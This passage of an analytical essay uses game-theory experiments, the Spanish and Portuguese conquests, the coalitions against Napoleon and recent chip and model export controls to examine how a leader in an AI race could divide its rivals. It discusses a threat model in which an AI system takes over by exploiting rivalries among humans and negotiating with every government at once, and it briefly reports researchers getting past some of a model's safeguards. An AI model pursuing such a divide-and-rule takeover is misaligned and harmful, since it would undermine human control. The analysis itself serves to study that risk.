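The seller may need to pay almost nothing if it approaches the buyers one at a time. The first buyer knows that if it refuses, the seller can pay the second 336 and still keep the newcomer out, so the first should accept even 1 point. Similarly, if A expected the leader to win over B regardless, A would expect to lose 6 either way and should accept any payment.

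The newcomer is fairly similar to a joint AI project that needs customers in several countries to recover its costs. If an American developer signed one large country to an exclusive contract, the project might have too few customers left. An American demand for exclusive alignment could have the same effect, even if unintended.

Unlike states, developers face a legal limit on exclusive contracts. Landeo (2015), in *Exclusionary Vertical Restraints and Antitrust*, explains that American courts weigh the harm from an exclusive contract against its benefits, and that a challenge generally fails unless such contracts close off about 30 to 40% of the market. A developer could still divide its rivals with exclusive contracts that stay within that limit, or by offering them something else, such as computing power.

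Posner, Spier and Vermeule's *Divide and Conquer* (2010) finds the same kind of strategy in labour law, bankruptcy, lawsuits and imperial rule. It analyses the strategy using the stag hunt, in which each player wants to cooperate only if the others will, and a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player could gain by betraying the others but holds back to keep their future cooperation.

In the repeated game, the longer a member expects the coalition to last, the more the leader must offer it to leave. If cooperation is worth 1 a year to A and A expects it to continue for eight years, the leader has to offer more than 8. If A expects the coalition to collapse in two years, an offer just over 2 is enough. A leader might therefore save money by persuading A that B is about to leave. Posner and his co-authors also note that dividing a group can benefit everyone else. For example, a competition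 authority helps a cartel's customers when it offers leniency to the first member that confesses.

A leader may be able to divide its rivals without paying any of them. In *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (2004), Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier ask how rulers such as Mobutu in Zaire and Trujillo in the Dominican Republic could exploit nearly everyone and stay in power. In their model, one group can propose removing the ruler, but it needs another group to agree. The ruler can respond by punishing the group that made the proposal and using the proceeds to reward the other for refusing. If both groups expect this response, neither makes the proposal, and the ruler never has to pay the reward.

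Suppose two groups each produce 10 a year and the ruler takes 6 from each. If the first group proposes a revolt, the ruler takes all 10 from it, stops taxing the second group and gives the second group a small bonus. The second group now has slightly more than the 10 it would have that year without the ruler, so it refuses to join. The first group has nothing, whereas it would have kept 4 by staying quiet. If both groups foresee this, neither proposes a revolt, and the ruler takes 6 from each without paying a bribe.

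Acemoglu and his co-authors find that this strategy works better when the ruler has money from natural resources or foreign aid, and when the groups are short-sighted. A group that cares about the future will ask for more, because a successful revolt would free it from the tax permanently. The model could fit a leader that controls a scarce supply of chips. Such a leader could take chips from any government that proposed a coalition and give them to the government that had received the proposal. If governments expected this, an observer would see no coalition and no offer to divide it, and might wrongly conclude that the governments did not want to unite.

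### Testing separate offers in the laboratory

Boone and colleagues tested their version of the game in 2010 with 198 students in Copenhagen. Each student played one type of game twenty times, always as a seller or always as a buyer, with different partners from round to round. No student played the newcomer. In the table, exclusion means at least one buyer signed, and the cost is the total the seller paid when this happened.

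| How the seller made its offers | Predicted exclusion | Actual exclusion | Predicted cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same offer to both buyers | 0–100% | 53% | 0–450 | 286 |
| Separate offers at the same time | 100% | 59% | 0–336 | 254 |
| One buyer at a time, second sees the first offer | 100% | 81% | 0–1 | 248 |
| One buyer at a time, first offer hidden | 100% | 74% | 0–1 | 261 |

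Being able to make separate offers did not in itself help the sellers much, as the difference between 53% and 59% was not statistically significant. Approaching the buyers one at a time did raise exclusion significantly, but it was expensive. The first buyers almost never accepted an offer of 35 points or less, and the average offer to them was above 180.

The first buyers' refusals made sense. When the first buyer refused in the version with visible offers, the second accepted only 51% of the time. Refusing was therefore worth about 329 points on average, and a first buyer did better by accepting only if the offer was above about 164. The second buyers were less predictable than the theory assumes, partly because sellers did not always offer them enough. But a quarter of them refused even when the offer was high enough to make signing profitable.

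Sellers who made separate offers to two buyers at the same time earned more by making both a moderate offer than by making a large offer to only one. Those who offered one buyer more than 335 points and the other little or nothing earned 119 points on average, compared with 183 for all other combinations. Those who offered each buyer between 36 and 235 points earned 208. A leader might likewise do better by making modest offers to several followers and relying on their distrust of one another than by giving one follower everything it wants.

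The advantage of approaching buyers one at a time may depend on the buyers' earlier experience. In an earlier experiment, Boone and colleagues had the same students play the equal-offer game first. Approaching buyers one at a time then increased exclusion only if the second buyer could not see the first offer. The researchers suggest that buyers who had already done well by refusing together were harder to divide. If so, followers that have cooperated successfully before may be able to resist offers that would divide newer partners.

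Followers might also protect themselves by talking to one another. Landeo and Spier (2009), in *Naked Exclusion*, ran a similar experiment in which some buyers could communicate before deciding. When the seller had to make both buyers the same offer, communication reduced exclusion and led to more generous offers. Among buyers who could communicate, exclusion was more likely when the seller could make them different offers. Landeo and Spier also report in the 2008 working paper that sellers used divide-and-conquer offers more often when buyers could talk. Communication therefore protects buyers best when a rule requires the seller to treat them equally. For governments, the equivalent might be an agreement to accept only terms that the leader offers to all of them.

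In a later experiment, *Exclusive Dealing and Market Foreclosure* (2012), Landeo and Spier added a fourth player to play the newcomer. Exclusion fell when the newcomer could communicate with the buyers. A joint AI project might similarly benefit from having someone to speak for it in every capital, because each government otherwise hears about it mainly from rivals or from the leader.

In another series of experiments, a leader can take from one follower, the victim, and share with another, the beneficiary. In *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (Cason and Mui, 2015), the leader decides whether to take money from the victim and give part of it to the beneficiary, and the two followers can then resist together. They succeeded in doing so 15% of the time when communication was restricted and 58% of the time when they could write whatever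 they liked. Victims started writing sooner and wrote more, while beneficiaries more often suggested giving in.

Most of this improvement came from letting people write messages in their own words, not from giving them more chances to signal what they intended. In a message, people can appeal to fairness or explain that the beneficiary may be the next victim, which they cannot do with a simple signal of intent. Diplomats can make the same arguments in conversation, so formal declarations may be a poor substitute for it.

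These results seem more hopeful than Landeo and Spier's, possibly because the sellers in Landeo and Spier's experiment could respond to the threat of a joint refusal by offering one buyer a better deal. A leader in an AI race can do this too, so the 58% may be too optimistic for its followers.

Dealing with one another repeatedly might also help governments resist, but *Coordinating Resistance Through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2014) finds that repetition alone is far from enough to deter leaders, and that communication between the followers is critical. In another experiment, Cason and Mui replaced each individual with a group. Leaders tried to divide their followers, and followers resisted, as often as before. This makes the results somewhat more relevant to governments and companies, which also decide as groups.

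The experiments on exclusive contracts and on resistance leave out much that matters in an AI race. The players had no border disputes or earlier quarrels, so the experiments provide little evidence about the rivalry coefficient. The sellers also paid as soon as a buyer signed. The experiments can therefore show what price a follower will accept, but not whether it will trust a leader to pay.

### Whether the leader will keep its promise

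A leader often has to deliver what it promises over many years, as when it offers access to future models. In the example with A and B, the most it can promise without a net loss is its whole gain of 10. A then refuses if it thinks the leader is less than 60% likely to deliver, because A needs an expected value of at least 6. If A also gains 2 from B's loss, it needs only 4 from the leader, and the threshold falls to 40%.

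A leader that intends to pay still keeps less if A doubts its promise. If A thinks payment is 80% likely, the leader has to promise 7.5 to make the offer worth 6 to A. The leader then keeps 2.5 if it pays in full, compared with almost 4 if A trusted it completely.

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives the best-known account of this commitment problem. Two states may fight even though both would prefer a bargain. A state that is growing stronger cannot make a binding promise not to demand more later, so the other may fight while it still has a chance. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) attributes many such failures to large, rapid shifts in power. The rising state may be unable to concede enough today to make up for what the other will lose once the balance has shifted.

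Suppose the leader's gain of 10 arrives at 2 a year for five years, and it promises to pass all of it on to A as it arrives. A and B can stop the leader only during the first two years, after which it will be too strong. The leader has to keep A out of the coalition only for those two years, so A can count on only two payments, worth 4. That is less than the 6 A would lose by accepting, so it refuses. With the rivalry, A would lose only 4, so it is indifferent. If the leader grew so fast that the window closed after one year, A could count on only 2 and would refuse with or without the rivalry. A fast-growing leader may have more to promise, but its rivals have less reason to expect it to keep its promises.

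The leader can partly solve this by delivering chips to A up front, since A can keep using them whatever the leader does later. But once A has the chips, it might still join B. The leader can protect itself by sending them in batches, though A then has to trust the leader to send the later ones.

A promise to favour A over B is particularly hard to keep. Landeo describes a monopolist that supplies two competing companies. One of them would pay a high price to be the only customer, but once it has paid, the monopolist can earn more by supplying its competitor too. The company foresees this and pays less. Similarly, a leader that has won A over with an advantage in chips may then be tempted to sell chips to B. A would then lose its gain of 2 from B's loss, so A should ask for 6 unless the leader can commit to keeping B out.

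In an experiment by Martin, Normann and Snyder that Landeo reviews, total profits were close to the monopoly level when the contracts were public or when the monopolist had merged with one of its customers. Both arrangements made the monopolist's promise more believable. Landeo and Spier also found that secret offers weakened a seller's power to exclude, so a leader may gain from publishing its terms. But Stalin might have found it harder to accept Germany's offer in public, and a middle power that betrays its partners may want to hide what it received.

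With AI, a follower may also struggle to tell whether the leader has kept its promise. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the cost of automating work is falling quickly, while checking the work still depends on scarce human time. If a leader promised A its best model, A would have to find out whether the model was as good as the one the leader used itself and whether it was safe to rely on. The harder this is to check, the less A should count on the promise.

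A higher cost of checking leaves A less sure of what it will receive, so it demands a larger promise, while a higher coefficient for its rivalry with B makes it accept a smaller one. Catalini and colleagues expect competitive pressure to lead companies to use AI systems they have not verified. A government that badly wanted to get ahead of its neighbour might likewise accept a model it could not check, even if it saw only a 40% chance of getting what the leader had promised.

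A follower can rely less on a growing leader's distant promises when the leader can give it something valuable now. A may accept an offer even though it knows the leader will probably break its promise one day, because it expects B to harm it sooner. Suppose B will take 3 from A within a year unless the leader protects A at once. That protection is worth 3 to A, so even if A gains nothing else from B's loss, it needs only 3 more to make up its loss of 6. If the leader promises a further 10 later, A should accept as long as it thinks the leader is at least 30% likely to deliver, compared with 60% before.

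The threat from China strengthens the case for Japan and India to accept the American lead in return for protection. Similarly, a small developer that will run out of money in a year may worry more about the company competing for its next customers than about which company will dominate the industry in ten years. Whether a rival should accept the leader's offer depends on what happens after the nearer danger has passed. If the other rival is too weak by then to help, the one that accepted will have to face the leader alone.

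The Soviet Union took Germany's offer in 1939 and gained territory and almost two years of peace. Germany used that time to defeat France, so when it invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, France had no army left to draw German forces west. Many of the peoples who joined Cortés and Pizarro feared a nearer enemy more than the Spanish.

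## Conquests in which invaders used local rivalries

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and two years later he and his local allies had destroyed the Aztec Empire. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, argues that a small force can occasionally take over a large region quickly, citing this conquest, Francisco Pizarro's conquest of the Inca Empire, and Afonso de Albuquerque's capture of ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

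Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, argued that the conquerors had a tiny share of the region's power and only moderately better technology and diplomacy, and that they won largely by allying with some locals against others. He was disputing the claim that nobody could take over the world without first having more power than everyone else combined. Under that claim, an AI system would have to start with the resources of a great state or grow far faster than the rest of the world. He was writing about an AI system acting on its own, but a state or developer might also win this way while far short of a decisive strategic advantage.

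### How the Aztec Empire fell

The Aztec empire was an alliance of three cities led by Tenochtitlan. It collected tribute from its subject cities but left them their own rulers and armies, and relied on fear of retaliation to keep them loyal, according to Gardiner's *The Aztec Empire*, a student's study of Aztec strategy. Tlaxcala, about 100 kilometres to the east, had never submitted. It fought major battles against the empire in 1503, 1506 and 1517, but had too few warriors to invade unless the empire's own cities deserted it.

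Tlaxcala attacked the Spaniards when they reached its border in September 1519. Hassig argues in *Xicotencatl* that Tlaxcala was winning after about two weeks of fighting. Almost a fifth of the Spaniards were dead, nearly all the others were wounded, and they were running low on food and weapons. Yet Tlaxcala's rulers chose to ally with the Spaniards.

Hassig explains Tlaxcala's alliance with the Spaniards partly by Spanish guns, crossbows and horsemen, which could break formations that central Mexican armies with equal weapons found hard to break. Suppose the Aztecs had strength 10, Tlaxcala 6 and the Spaniards 1. If strengths were added together, Tlaxcala and the Spaniards would have 7 and still lose. If Spanish weapons also made Tlaxcala's army 70% more effective, the two would have 6 × 1.7 + 1 = 11.2 and could win. Tlaxcala could easily have destroyed the Spaniards, but it would then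 have faced the Aztecs alone.

Tlaxcala was also divided. It was a confederation of four provinces, and the two strongest competed for control. Xicotencatl the Younger, the heir to one of them, commanded the army and stood to gain prestige from a victory. Maxixcatl, who ruled the other, favoured peace. When the rulers ordered Xicotencatl to stop fighting, he refused until Maxixcatl's troops withdrew, leaving him too few men to continue.

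Navarrete Linares (2019) gives more weight to fear in *La guerra de Tlaxcala*. Cortés raided towns before dawn, killed unarmed people, burned houses and cut off the hands of 50 envoys whom he accused of spying. Navarrete Linares thinks this apparently limitless violence convinced the Tlaxcalans to turn it against their own enemies. Both explanations are plausible, because the raids made it more dangerous to keep fighting and the prospect of defeating the Aztecs made peace attractive. The case therefore doesn't settle whether rewards divide opponents better than threats do.

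Tlaxcala soon benefited from the alliance. The nearby city of Cholula had switched its allegiance from Tlaxcala to the Aztecs within the previous two years. In October 1519 the Spaniards killed Cholula's nobles and installed a new ruler, which brought the city back into alliance with Tlaxcala. Spanish accounts claim that Cholula was plotting an ambush with a hidden Aztec army. Hassig finds no evidence of such an army and thinks the Tlaxcalans probably directed Cortés to the city, which was not on his route to Tenochtitlan.

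The Spaniards needed Tlaxcala most in the summer of 1520, after the Aztecs drove them out of Tenochtitlan. More than 865 Spaniards and 1,000 Tlaxcalans had died. At first the survivors had to buy food and water with the gold and jewels they had carried out, according to the American Historical Association's *The Reconquest of Mexico*. Xicotencatl argued for ending the alliance, but the other rulers renewed it in return for greater concessions, including lordship over Cholula and two other cities.

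Cortés then used another rivalry, this one in Texcoco, one of the empire's three ruling cities. Its king remained loyal to the Aztecs, but Ixtlilxochitl led a rival faction that joined the Spaniards and gave them a base near the lake. Tlaxcalans cut the timber for 13 ships that Cortés could use to control the water around Tenochtitlan. The capital imported much of its food and drinking water, so a blockade could starve it.

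Estimates of the army that besieged Tenochtitlan in 1521 vary widely. Michel Oudijk and Matthew Restall's chapter in Matthew and Oudijk's *Indian Conquistadors* (2007) gives about 500 Spaniards and at least 24,000 indigenous allies. New World Encyclopedia's *Battle of Tenochtitlan* gives roughly 1,000 to 1,400 Spaniards and 80,000 allies, and Kokotajlo puts the allies at up to 200,000. Even the lowest of these ratios is 48 allies to each Spaniard. The allies could also leave. When the Aztecs captured 68 Spaniards in a battle that June, many allies went home, and Hassig notes that nobody punished them for leaving.

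### What the allies received

Cortés had Xicotencatl hanged for desertion shortly before the siege began, although Hassig doubts that he deserted and suspects that Cortés and a rival Tlaxcalan commander wanted to get rid of him. By then Cortés had allies in Texcoco and the timber for his ships, so offending part of Tlaxcala was less risky.

Tlaxcala obtained privileges, but never lordship over its neighbours. In 1535 the Spanish king, Charles V, guaranteed that it would always belong to the Crown (Díaz Serrano, 2012, *La República de Tlaxcala ante el rey de España*). This protected it from the *encomienda*, under which individual Spaniards received the tribute and labour of indigenous communities. Tlaxcala had to send delegations across the Atlantic to secure and renew such promises. In 1552 its council planned to send another, with a painting of Tlaxcala's part in the conquest to remind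 the king of what he owed it (council minutes, reproduced in Marshall, *Tlaxcala Under Spanish Rule*).

The alliance with the Spaniards did not protect Tlaxcalans from their new rulers. In the late 1520s a missionary campaign against the old religion killed several priests and nobles, and Díaz Serrano writes that some of them had fought beside the Spaniards a few years earlier. *Litigious Paupers*, a thesis on colonial Tlaxcala, describes exploitative labour systems that people resisted through violence, flight and lawsuits. The authorities of Xochimilco, another ally, told the king that more than 1,100 of their warriors had gone on later Spanish campaigns and none had returned.

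Tlaxcala did better than it would have as an enemy of Spain, but worse than the terms it had negotiated. Its leverage was greatest in 1520, when the Spaniards could not have survived without its help. Once the Aztecs had fallen and more Spaniards had arrived, it could not enforce those terms. This is another example of the commitment problem, made worse because the Tlaxcalans could see only a few hundred Spaniards and had little idea how many more might follow.

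### How Peru and the Indian Ocean differed

Pizarro reached the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The emperor Atahualpa had just defeated his brother in a war of succession. Pizarro promised a peaceful meeting, seized Atahualpa and issued orders through him for months. In Mexico the Spaniards also took the emperor hostage, but they still needed a huge allied army to capture his capital. The Inca state was more centralised, and Atahualpa's forces held back, perhaps because they feared endangering his life.

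After killing Atahualpa, Pizarro allied with some of the Inca elite, took the capital, Cuzco, and ruled through another member of the royal family, Manco Inca. Manco rebelled in 1536 and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but could not retake Cuzco. The Spaniards had indigenous allies even during the rebellion. They did not finish conquering the region until 1572.

Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers. He took Goa in 1510, encouraged by Timoji, a local Hindu privateer who opposed the city's Muslim ruler, and took Malacca the following year. No epidemic or civil war helped him, and some of his opponents had more cannon. Kokotajlo therefore treats his conquests as evidence that local division and a moderate advantage can be enough for conquest.

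Albuquerque wanted ports that his ships could supply and defend, and he did not try to rule the empires behind them. Kokotajlo overstates Albuquerque's success by writing that he had completed Portugal's plan to control Indian Ocean trade by 1513. Albuquerque's attack on Aden failed that year, so rival merchants could still use the Red Sea. His campaigns are good evidence that a small naval power can gain from local quarrels without help from disease, but weaker evidence about conquering a whole state.

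### Disease and the choice of cases

Critics argued that Kokotajlo had neglected disease, which killed a large part of the population of the Americas. He added a caveat that such conquests might require "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew it after reading three history books. He mainly replied that the invaders would have been hopelessly outnumbered even if disease had killed nine-tenths of their opponents. Critics answered that a society that loses so many people, including its leaders, loses more than nine-tenths of its ability to resist.

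The timing in Mexico supports Kokotajlo on one point. Smallpox cannot explain why Tlaxcala allied with Cortés, because it arrived in 1520, after the alliance had formed. It may still have affected the result of the war, since it killed the new Aztec ruler, Cuitlahuac, while he was preparing to resist. It also killed Maxixcatl, the Spaniards' best supporter in Tlaxcala. In Peru, an epidemic probably killed the previous emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived. If so, disease helped cause the civil war that divided the empire.

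Disease also changed the balance between the Spaniards and their allies. In an army of 500 Spaniards and 24,000 allies, about 2% are Spaniards. If an epidemic kills half the allies and spares the Spaniards, that share rises to 4%. More epidemics followed over the next decades while Spanish settlers kept arriving, which made it harder for the allies to insist on the terms they had agreed.

Another objection is that Kokotajlo chose famous successes. He replies that three such conquests by people from the same small region, within a few decades, are unlikely to be a coincidence. He also says that the conquistadors had few failures. He started with Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that he would find a similar story from the same period, and then found Albuquerque.

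That search could find another success but could not show how often such expeditions failed. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four made it back to Spanish territory. Juan Ponce de León died of a wound he received while trying to settle Florida in 1521, and Hernando de Soto died on an expedition through the same region two decades later. A Portuguese attack on Calicut failed in 1510. Florida had no large empire with resentful subject cities, so the Florida failures may support the idea that invaders need local rivalries. But all four failures count against the idea that European technology and cunning were usually enough.

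### Who was using whom

The allies were so numerous that it is debatable whether these were Spanish conquests at all. In Matthew and Oudijk's collection, Oudijk and Restall write of the Spaniards' "utter dependence" on indigenous warriors. They also suggest that the later campaigns partly followed the Aztec pattern of expansion, in which each conquered or allied city supplied soldiers for the next war. Restall attributes Spanish success mainly to the combination of epidemic disease, indigenous disunity and metal weapons.

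Many of Spain's indigenous allies saw themselves as conquerors. UNC Press' *Laura E. Matthew on Indigenous conquistadors and complex identities in Guatemala* (2012) describes a painted cloth on which the people of Quauhquechollan, in central Mexico, recorded their part in the invasion of Guatemala, with the Spaniards as minor figures. In 1584 a lord from Tepexi, in what is now Puebla, claimed that his grandfather had conquered as many as 20 towns for Spain before Tenochtitlan fell, and about 30 witnesses supported him. He wanted an exemption from tribute, so he had reason to exaggerate. Spanish writers had reason to play down the allies' role and often left them out. But Spanish and indigenous records both describe thousands of allied soldiers, so the general picture is reliable even if the totals are not.

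It is more accurate to say that a coalition of many cities, with the Spaniards as one member, defeated Tenochtitlan than that 500 men conquered an empire. But the Spaniards ended up ruling the other members, which still needs explaining. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment could have done the same, mainly because they would have lacked the Spaniards' experience of conquest elsewhere. Being outsiders may also have helped the Spaniards. A city that would not accept Tlaxcala as its leader might accept a foreigner with no history in the region, particularly one who seemed too weak to stay in charge.

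The Spaniards also quarreled among themselves, which their opponents might have exploited. Cortés had sailed in defiance of Cuba's governor, Diego Velázquez, who sent Narváez to arrest him. Pizarro's followers later fought a civil war. Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler managed to ally with one group of invaders, defeat the other and come out on top. He attributes this partly to the conquistadors' better diplomacy but mostly to other causes, and supposes that they were united in the ways that mattered.

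Some rulers tried to exploit divisions among the invaders. Spanish accounts report that Moctezuma, the Aztec emperor, exchanged messages with Narváez. Cortés defeated Narváez in a surprise attack before these contacts led to anything, and then offered the beaten soldiers a share in the conquest. They had little to lose by joining him, whereas joining the Aztecs would have cut them off from home. In Peru, Manco sheltered some of the losers of the Spanish civil war, and in the mid-1540s a group of them murdered him, apparently hoping for a pardon. The invaders fought one another over who would profit from the conquest, but either side could expect to do better under a Spanish rival than under an independent local ruler. Tlaxcala had no similar reason to prefer the Aztecs to the Spaniards.

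Distance also protected the invaders. An Aztec envoy could not visit Cuba to offer Velázquez a deal or learn how many soldiers Spain could send. But Cortés could speak to people in the discontented cities he passed through, using an interpreter, Malintzin, who knew the local language.

### Why the coalition against Napoleon eventually held

European governments had more time to learn from their mistakes in dealing with Napoleon. France was already making separate peaces with its enemies before he took power, beginning with Prussia and Spain in 1795. In 1797 Napoleon, like Germany in 1939, used someone else's land to secure an agreement. He made peace with Austria by giving it most of the territory of Venice, a neutral republic.

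Prussia stayed out of the war in 1805 while Napoleon defeated Austria and Russia, and then accepted Hanover from him, which belonged to the British king. In 1806 it learned that Napoleon had offered to return Hanover to Britain. Prussia went to war and lost its main armies within weeks, before Russian help could reach it. In 1807 Russia made its own peace, and Prussia lost about half its territory. Austria fought Napoleon again in 1809, without Russia or Prussia, and lost. By 1812 both Austria and Prussia were supplying soldiers for his invasion of Russia.

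Napoleon lost most of an army of roughly 600,000 in his 1812 invasion of Russia, so a coalition could now expect to defeat him. This was probably the most important change from earlier wars, but it did not ensure that the coalition would hold. Napoleon raised a new army and won two battles in the spring of 1813, after which Russia and Prussia agreed to an armistice. In earlier wars, one of them might then have accepted a separate peace.

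This time the allies' agreements gave them more to lose by leaving the coalition. In February 1813 Russia promised to fight until Prussia regained its pre-1806 strength, which Prussia was unlikely to achieve through a separate peace. In June Britain promised both money on condition that neither made peace alone. Britain could in effect outbid Napoleon because it was rich and hard for him to invade. Austria offered to mediate, but joined the coalition in August after Napoleon failed to accept its terms in time. In September Austria, Prussia and Russia signed further treaties agreeing not to negotiate separately.

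The allies also agreed to retreat when Napoleon led an army himself and to attack his marshals instead, so that he could not easily defeat the allies one at a time. Each of their main armies contained troops from more than one country, which made it harder for a government to withdraw from the alliance. In October the combined armies defeated him at Leipzig.

The coalition still came close to splitting in early 1814. Russia wanted to overthrow Napoleon, while Austria worried that his fall would leave Russia too strong. The allies offered to let him keep the throne if France returned to roughly its borders before the revolutionary wars, but he held out for more after winning several battles in February. In March Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia signed the Treaty of Chaumont, an alliance meant to last 20 years. Each promised to provide 150,000 men and not to make a separate peace, and Britain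 also promised £5 million to the other three. Napoleon abdicated in April.

Napoleon's own choices therefore helped keep his enemies together. A generous offer to Austria in 1813 might have divided them again, although Austria had reason to distrust it after so many broken settlements. The allies were also still competing with one another. In January 1815 Austria and Britain signed a secret treaty with defeated France against Russia and Prussia, over the future of Poland and Saxony. Napoleon's return from exile two months later brought the four allies back together.

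### What the conquests can show about AI

As in Mexico, an outsider may be able to divide its opponents even if some of them are individually stronger, provided it offers one of them enough help against another. This condition is less demanding than the one in the earlier numerical examples, where the leader could beat any rival one-on-one. Followers can therefore make a mistake by judging a newcomer only on its present strength. Tlaxcala saw the Spaniards as a useful tool, which they were for about two years.

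The Napoleonic wars suggest that followers can correct such mistakes if they survive long enough to try again. Prussia, Austria and Russia had all made bargains with Napoleon and learned how little those bargains were worth. Britain, a richer ally, also paid them to fight, and Napoleon's defeat in Russia made victory likely. Because these changes came close together, we can't tell from this case alone whether the coalition would have held without any one of them. Napoleon was also close to dominating Europe by land, the kind of threat that great powers have most consistently allied against.

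These cases don't give a probability that an AI system, developer or state could win by dividing everyone else. The invaders succeeded in all three of Kokotajlo's cases. Adding the expeditions of Ponce de León, Narváez and de Soto lowers the success rate to three out of six, and adding the attacks on Calicut and Aden lowers it to three out of eight. A different definition of an attempt would give another figure. The cases are also not independent, since Pizarro could copy Cortés and both could draw on earlier Spanish conquests in the Caribbean.

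Even an accurate success rate for sixteenth-century expeditions would not apply to AI. Horses and steel gave the Spaniards an advantage that their opponents could not quickly copy, whereas followers in AI have often copied a leader within months. Governments can also talk to one another instantly, and they know far more about American and Chinese developers than Tlaxcala knew about Spain. But an AI system might be able to negotiate with every government at once, which Cortés could not do.

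## Cutting off chips and models: how US allies responded

The United States cannot keep advanced chipmaking out of China without the help of a few allies. On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. It also required American citizens and residents to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make such chips.

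Washington could enforce the chip rules largely by itself, because American companies designed the best AI chips and TSMC used American technology to make them. Restricting chipmaking equipment alone was harder. If American toolmakers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research stopped selling to a Chinese factory, the factory could still buy many of its machines from ASML in the Netherlands or Tokyo Electron in Japan, and the American companies would lose customers.

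### What the Netherlands and Japan agreed to

In January 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an agreement, which they did not publish. Japan's controls on 23 types of chipmaking equipment took effect in July. In September the Netherlands began to require licences for ASML's more advanced deep-ultraviolet lithography machines. The Dutch government had already kept ASML from selling China its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. Neither country's rules named China as the target.

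The controls did not reduce ASML's Chinese sales at first. China's share of the company's sales rose from about 14% in 2022 to about 36% in 2024 because Chinese factories hurried to buy the machines they could still get. The larger cost to ASML and Tokyo Electron comes later, as they give up sales of better machines and Chinese toolmakers gain customers who would have preferred foreign equipment.

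China could also retaliate. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its rules, China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences. Chipmakers use both metals, and China was the main producer. Beijing cited national security and did not mention the Netherlands, but the timing made the announcement look like a warning.

Neither ally is publicly known to have received much in return. Much of what Washington offered was probably the chance to avoid direct US control over their exports. ASML's machines contain American parts, so Washington could claim the right to license their export itself. In October 2023 it did so for some older machines that the Dutch rules had left out, and the Netherlands took over the licensing of those machines a year later. In December 2024 the United States extended its controls to more equipment made abroad. It exempted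 Japan and the Netherlands, which had comparable rules, but not South Korea. By complying, the two governments kept the power to license their own companies' exports, within limits that Washington had largely set.

Japan and the Netherlands bandwagoned with the United States on the main question and bargained over the details, such as which machines to restrict, when to start and who would issue the licences. Neither tried to limit American power. Japan also had its own reason to help, because it was worried about China's armed forces, so Walt would call its controls partly balancing against China. That explanation fits the Netherlands less well, and American pressure probably mattered more there. The Dutch case gives some support to Izumikawa's view that coercion can work as well as rewards, at least on a country that depends on the coercer for its defence.

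### Country tiers and sales to China

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, could have bought advanced chips almost freely. About 120 countries would have faced limits on how much computing power they could import. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes would have remained cut off.

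The rule split the European Union between two tiers. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) points out that western European countries were in the first tier and much of eastern Europe was in the second. Whether or not Washington intended to divide the EU, the rule gave its members different interests. Poland had much to gain from a joint protest, while France already had what it needed. The European Commission objected on behalf of all the members. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, so nobody can know whether the tiers would have divided Europe.

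American policy on chip sales to China has changed several times. In April 2025 the US government stopped Nvidia from selling the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with earlier rules. That summer it allowed the sales in return for a promised 15% of the revenue. Under a rule of January 2026, officials consider applications to sell the much stronger H200 case by case. Nvidia may sell China at most half as many as it sells to American customers, and the government collects 25% through a tariff. Sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained prohibited.

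These reversals created a commitment problem for the allies, because a country that gives up Chinese customers to support American policy cannot be sure the policy will last as long as its losses. Japan and the Netherlands had withheld machines so that China could not make good AI chips, and Washington was now willing to sell China such chips and take a share of the proceeds. In November 2026 it tightened policy again, announcing restrictions on shipments to South-East Asia and on remote access.

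### Who had Mythos before the June order

Withholding chipmaking machines slows a country down over years, but a developer can withdraw a model within hours. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools.

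The first partners were American. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, count 12 technology and financial companies, followed by about 40 software companies. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations, based in more than 15 countries. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) puts the number of countries at 15 and the total number of organisations at about 200, and reports that Anthropic declined to name the new ones.

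Herrera and Nolan give different figures, partly from the Washington Post. Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and the government approved it. The company later told officials that it had added about 50 more. The total of about 161 probably describes roughly the same group as Anthropic's 150.

One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Some accounts identified it as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. A source close to Anthropic said that several weeks before the crisis, Anthropic had quickly cut off a global telecommunications company at the government's request. At least one foreign organisation must therefore have had access by then. Others on the list may not yet have had access when the order came, because Anthropic required new partners to meet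 its security standards first.

The EU negotiated access for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, only in early June, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The first American companies had received access about two months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test the safeguards on Fable 5, which shares an underlying model with the new Mythos 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and for three days customers in Paris or Seoul could use it on the same terms as Americans.

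### From Amazon's warning to a worldwide shutdown

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5, found a way past some of its safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the government too.

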